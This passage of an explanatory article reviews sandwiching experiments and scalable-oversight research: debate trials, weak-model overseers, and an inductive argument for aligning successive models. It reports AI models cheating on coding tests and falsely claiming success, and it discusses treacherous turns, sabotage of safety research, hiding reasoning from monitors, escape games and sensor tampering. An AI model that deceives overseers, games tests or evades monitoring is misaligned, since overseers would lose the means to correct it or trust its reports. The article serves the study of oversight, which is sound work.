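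With Gemini 2.5 Pro, documents met 35.9% of the requirements after an ordinary conversation and 55.4% with the new method, a relative improvement of 54%. But Google's coding tool, which asked the user nothing, produced documents that met 46.4%, and the new method improved on that by 19%. With GPT-5, the new method improved on the best alternative by 33%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by less than 4%.

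One real non-expert used the method on ten cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the target as the sessions went on, but the trial did not include a comparison with the same person using ordinary conversation.

The simulated users also had an advantage over Cotra's translators, because their instructions contained all the intended requirements. They knew what a good result looked like and only had to describe it when asked. Getting people to say what they want is part of supervising a model, but it is a different problem from judging claims that one doesn't know enough to check.

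The experiment includes a version of the retraining step that Bowman and colleagues skipped. The researchers trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever a simulated user replied "don't care". The average score rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding the expert stand-in's grades to the training signal raised it to 55.9%, but using those grades breaks the rule against expert help.

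### Why the results differ

The table sets the trials in which people answered questions beside the first experiment's result on MMLU.

| Trial | People alone | Model alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2–65.6% | 75.4% |
| *Confirmation bias*, conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| *Confirmation bias*, web research | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 73–74% |
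| Xu and colleagues, two candidate answers | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, three candidate answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | not reported | 57.6% |

Only Bowman's participants clearly beat the model, and they brought a good deal of their own knowledge. The gain Jain and colleagues found by combining answers had a similar source, since it came from sentences on which people were already more accurate than the fact-checker. People can clearly improve on a model when they know or can find out things that it gets wrong, but sandwiching experiments are supposed to test what happens when people mostly lack that knowledge and can't get it.

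The more accurate the model, the more selective people must be in overruling it. To improve on a model that is right 75% of the time, people must correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. In the conversation study, they corrected about 38% of errors and spoiled about 18% of right answers. That is roughly twice the rate, which shows some judgment but left them less accurate than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate would have to be more than 19 times as high.

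The choice of comparison matters just as much for debate. A judge who always believes a model will score 50% if the model is assigned the wrong side half the time, however much it knows, but will match the model's accuracy if it chooses its own side. The second score is usually much harder to beat. Michael and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, compared debate with a consultant that was assigned its side. *Confirmation bias* reported that there was no known published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model arguing for the answer it had chosen. The closest result is from Jain and colleagues, whose raters did better on the hardest sentences when they saw the model's evidence without its verdict.

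## Whether success carries over to models that no expert can check

Suppose a later trial goes better than these, and non-experts using a new method match the experts on one task after another. Developers would then want to know whether the method also works on a model that surpasses the experts, when no one can grade the result.

### The optimistic argument

In the appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra saw no particular reason for researchers' tools to stop working when a model went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. This assumes that the researchers have kept the experts' knowledge out of the tools, and that similar tools have worked in several domains and for supervisors at several levels of ability.

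The argument has some force because nothing changes for the supervisor when no expert can check the model. An English speaker who knows no French sees the same page of English whether or not a bilingual is available to check it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, extended this step into a chain in a 2025 comment on a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. Hubinger had argued that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem. Garriga-Alonso compared oversight to mathematical induction. His base case was Anthropic's Opus 3, which he considered already aligned. In the inductive step, an aligned model helps people align an only slightly more capable successor. He argued that the successor is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so developers can set its values early and then preserve them. As evidence that the step works, he cited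 the 2022 sandwiching experiment, which he said had worked "wonderfully".

His post *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* makes the same proposal and adds that models learn what is good and bad from their training text, which makes each successor easier to align. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

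### What the 2022 experiment tested

Bowman's experiment differed from Garriga-Alonso's description of it, in which people and AIs with some expertise supervised a stronger, misaligned model. The participants had only one model, which was both their assistant and the system they were overseeing. It was helpful and misled people only by making mistakes. Nobody trained a model on the participants' answers, and the experiment involved no successor model.

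The induction works only if, at every step, overseers can judge the work of a more capable model, training on their judgments produces an aligned model, and that model is then a trustworthy overseer itself. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

One person who replied to Garriga-Alonso thought the participants had beaten the assistant because people and models were good at different things, and that this advantage would disappear once models were better at everything. The same person was more impressed that people did better with the assistant than without it, since they must have drawn out knowledge they lacked. But the assistant's training text contained many correct answers by experts, and the right prompt or a little further training can make a model give similar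 answers. There is no text by superhuman experts for a model to imitate. If this explains why the assistant helped, it is a specific reason to expect trouble near the level of the best experts, where Cotra had seen no such reason.

Hubinger agreed that using each model to align the next was the main plan, and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. He worried that the gap between successive models would grow, because capabilities were improving exponentially. Another commenter objected that this depends on how capability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but the models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons have risen roughly linearly, which suggests a constant gap. Hubinger also reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. Garriga-Alonso accepted that this counted against his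 view, and that a proper test of sandwiching would probably have to wait for superhuman models or use weaker models as overseers.

### Conditions that may not last

Commenting on a draft of Cotra's appendix, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what else had to be true for such an experiment to succeed. The model might have been too weak to understand its overseers' psychology in detail. The training might have applied too little optimisation to find outputs that fooled the overseers. Circumstances might also have been the same in training and testing, whereas a very capable system would change its surroundings once deployed. Yudkowsky thought the experiments had some use, but wanted researchers to list the conditions on which their success might depend.

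The summarising project by Stiennon and colleagues, which Cotra admired, had already run into a mild version of the problem with optimisation. When they trained their model too hard against the reward model, it produced repetitive and offensive summaries, and they had to add a penalty for straying too far from human-written ones. Anyone could see that those summaries were bad, but in the translation experiment, harder training might produce fluent sentences that English speakers would approve and only a bilingual person would reject.

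Cotra's project plan partly answers Yudkowsky. Cotra asks researchers to show, or at least argue, that people wouldn't have to do much more oversight work if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer. Researchers can vary the size of the model and the amount of training while experts are still available to grade the results. The 2022 experiment had no training step, so it didn't test how well the overseers' judgment holds up under training. Changes that a system causes after its release are harder to study, because they begin after an experiment has ended.

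### Good behaviour under test

A sandwiching experiment measures how a model behaves while people are testing it. A model with its own aims might recognise the test and behave well until it could act on those aims, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to reveal this. She expected milder cases to come first, though, and thought researchers could look for the settings that produced them and study them there. She also thought a significant part of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures, which her projects were better suited to address.

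Milder misconduct has appeared in developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper also says that misconduct in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions.

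But researchers can only study the cases they catch, and Hubinger doubted that a model's written reasoning would always reveal its misbehavior. A model might be able to sabotage safety research just by reversing the sign of a few results, which takes little thought. Another commenter replied that careful cross-checking would force the model to reason at length about how to avoid detection, and that overseers could read this reasoning. A sandwiching experiment alone can't settle the question, because the experts would give the same grade to a trustworthy model and to one that behaved well only when tested.

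### Whether a general method exists

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was the reader who insisted on keeping the experts out and who gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that people had not yet put much effort into the problem, and that nobody knew whether it was "pretty easy" or "very hard". Wentworth answered that the lawyer and the business owner were one case among many. For example, a product designer who can also code does much better than one who has to work through an engineer, and someone who understands mortgages will probably get a better mortgage than a customer who relies on a well-meaning salesman.

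Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that a business owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as one who was already an expert. That would be too much work for a single contract, but AI might provide the same amount of thought by splitting the work among many assistants. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to live with the help of many clones of herself. Each would check one feature of one neighbourhood, others would combine the findings, and the original Cotra would make the final choice. Shah and Cotra both acknowledged that it is an open question whether many short pieces of work can add up to a year of study.

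The business cases are also imperfect comparisons, since an owner cannot retrain the lawyer, erase the lawyer's memory between questions or have two copies of the lawyer argue. But the later trials used some of these advantages, and none found a method that brought non-experts up to expert level in several subjects, so Wentworth's prediction has held so far. Cotra's point about effort also has some support. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

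### Questions without an agreed answer

Sandwiching also assumes that the experts are right. One commenter on Cotra's post imagined Mechanical Turk workers who mostly opposed abortion and experts who mostly supported abortion rights. A method that led the workers to train a model that gave the experts' answers would override the workers' values without correcting any mistake. Wentworth replied that the values that matter most for preventing a catastrophe are so widely shared that people rarely mention them. For example, nobody who asks for a full cauldron wants a flooded room. This is a good answer for disasters, but it leaves open how researchers should grade advice on questions that divide people.

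Bowkis and colleagues find a similar difficulty in alignment research. They examine a plan much like Garriga-Alonso's, in which AI agents and human researchers estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy that agent and it helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

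Experts may disagree, for instance, about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent, and their judgment may be wrong in systematic ways. If agents were trained on that judgment, the remaining errors would mainly be ones that reviewers tend to miss.

Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine, because the studies may all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming agent. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, the chance is at least 10%. Debate and similar methods can break a large question into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

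They still recommend a form of sandwiching. It could show which methods help non-experts, but not whether a method corrects errors that the experts share.

### Weaker models in place of people

With weaker models as overseers, researchers can vary the gap in ability and repeat an experiment many times. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against one another in four games, each between an overseer and an adversary:

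- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify the killer among them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- **Wargames:** an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome.

They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary in each game. If the adversary's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). The overseer therefore has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when the adversary's is 400 points higher.

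Engels and colleagues used these results to study chains like the one Garriga-Alonso proposed, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A smaller gap in capability between models makes each step more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more steps to reach the same final model.

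For example, suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. If neither role has an advantage between equally able models, overseeing the final model in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two about 58%. In this example, splitting the gap into small steps, as in the inductive argument, helps only when the game favours the overseer.

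Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames for a 400-point gap and the best number of steps. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge picking at random is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. In their blog summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers put it near zero beyond about 1,000 points, although in the paper Debate levels off at around 50%.

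These percentages are projections. The models listed in the summary range from 1103 to 1377 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The researchers also told the adversaries to deceive. They multiplied the results of single steps instead of running a chain, in which an error at one step could make later errors more likely.

Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to how developers would use oversight in training. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. This form of debate produced better judgments than open consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no measurable difference.

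Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The size of the gap in ability did not explain the results. Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic problems by itself and Pro solved 62.5%. It did not help gpt-oss-20B judge gpt-oss-120B, even though they were closer in ability, solving 59% and 68% of the coding problems. In the sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

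In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within about three points of the critic's. The judges had gained roughly the critics' level of knowledge, and the critics were free to give their own verdicts. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a critic tried to mislead the judge or shared the blind spots of the model it was criticising.

Experiments with weak models as overseers are an inexpensive way to find methods that fail as the capability gap grows, but they are poor evidence of how people would perform. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not weaker AI judges. A weak model has probably learned from much of the same text as a strong one, so it may miss errors that a person would notice, and it may also know things that a person doesn't. These experiments are more direct evidence about the later steps of an inductive chain, where models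 would do much of the overseeing, but the first step still depends on people.

### When models pass the experts

Once a model surpasses the best experts, they can no longer serve as graders. A model trained on their feedback also can't serve as the reference, because it no longer shows the best that the underlying model can do. Cotra gave the example of a model that picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst, and suggested three substitutes for the missing standard.

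One test is to give analysts and members of the public the same help. Researchers would train a separate model on each group's feedback, then compare the two models. If the method works, the participants' expertise should hardly matter, and the models should behave alike. A large difference would reveal a problem, but similar behaviour could also mean that the same assistant had misled both groups.

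Researchers could also wait for the outcome. They could train one model using hindsight about which stocks rose over a year, and compare it with a model trained on the assisted analysts' judgments. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for research, using problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff. Outcomes are the strongest of the substitutes because they don't depend on the judgment that researchers are testing. But this approach works only when the outcome is known reasonably soon and waiting is safe. Nobody should find out whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it and seeing what happens. Cotra thought it would be "scary" to rely entirely on outcomes to train superhuman models, because they might eventually interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure those outcomes.

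The remaining substitute is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Cotra suggested practising on AlphaGo Zero. If tools for examining it taught professional players something new about Go, analysts might later use similar tools to check whether a stock-picking model was really trying to choose the best stocks. Go is a good place to develop the tools because players can test new insights in games, but fuzzy tasks offer no such check. Yudkowsky expected the tools to give some warning at first but to stop working once a model could hide its thoughts from them. Hubinger thought that developers would already have lost if a model was actively trying to deceive their tools, and that they should therefore use the tools during training to prevent this.

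Cotra later wrote a post about how AI systems might take over, and a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic" about it. The post had deliberately assumed a naive safety effort, and she thought carefully built versions of debate and other oversight methods could make a significant difference. She expected researchers could test these methods through a framework like sandwiching.
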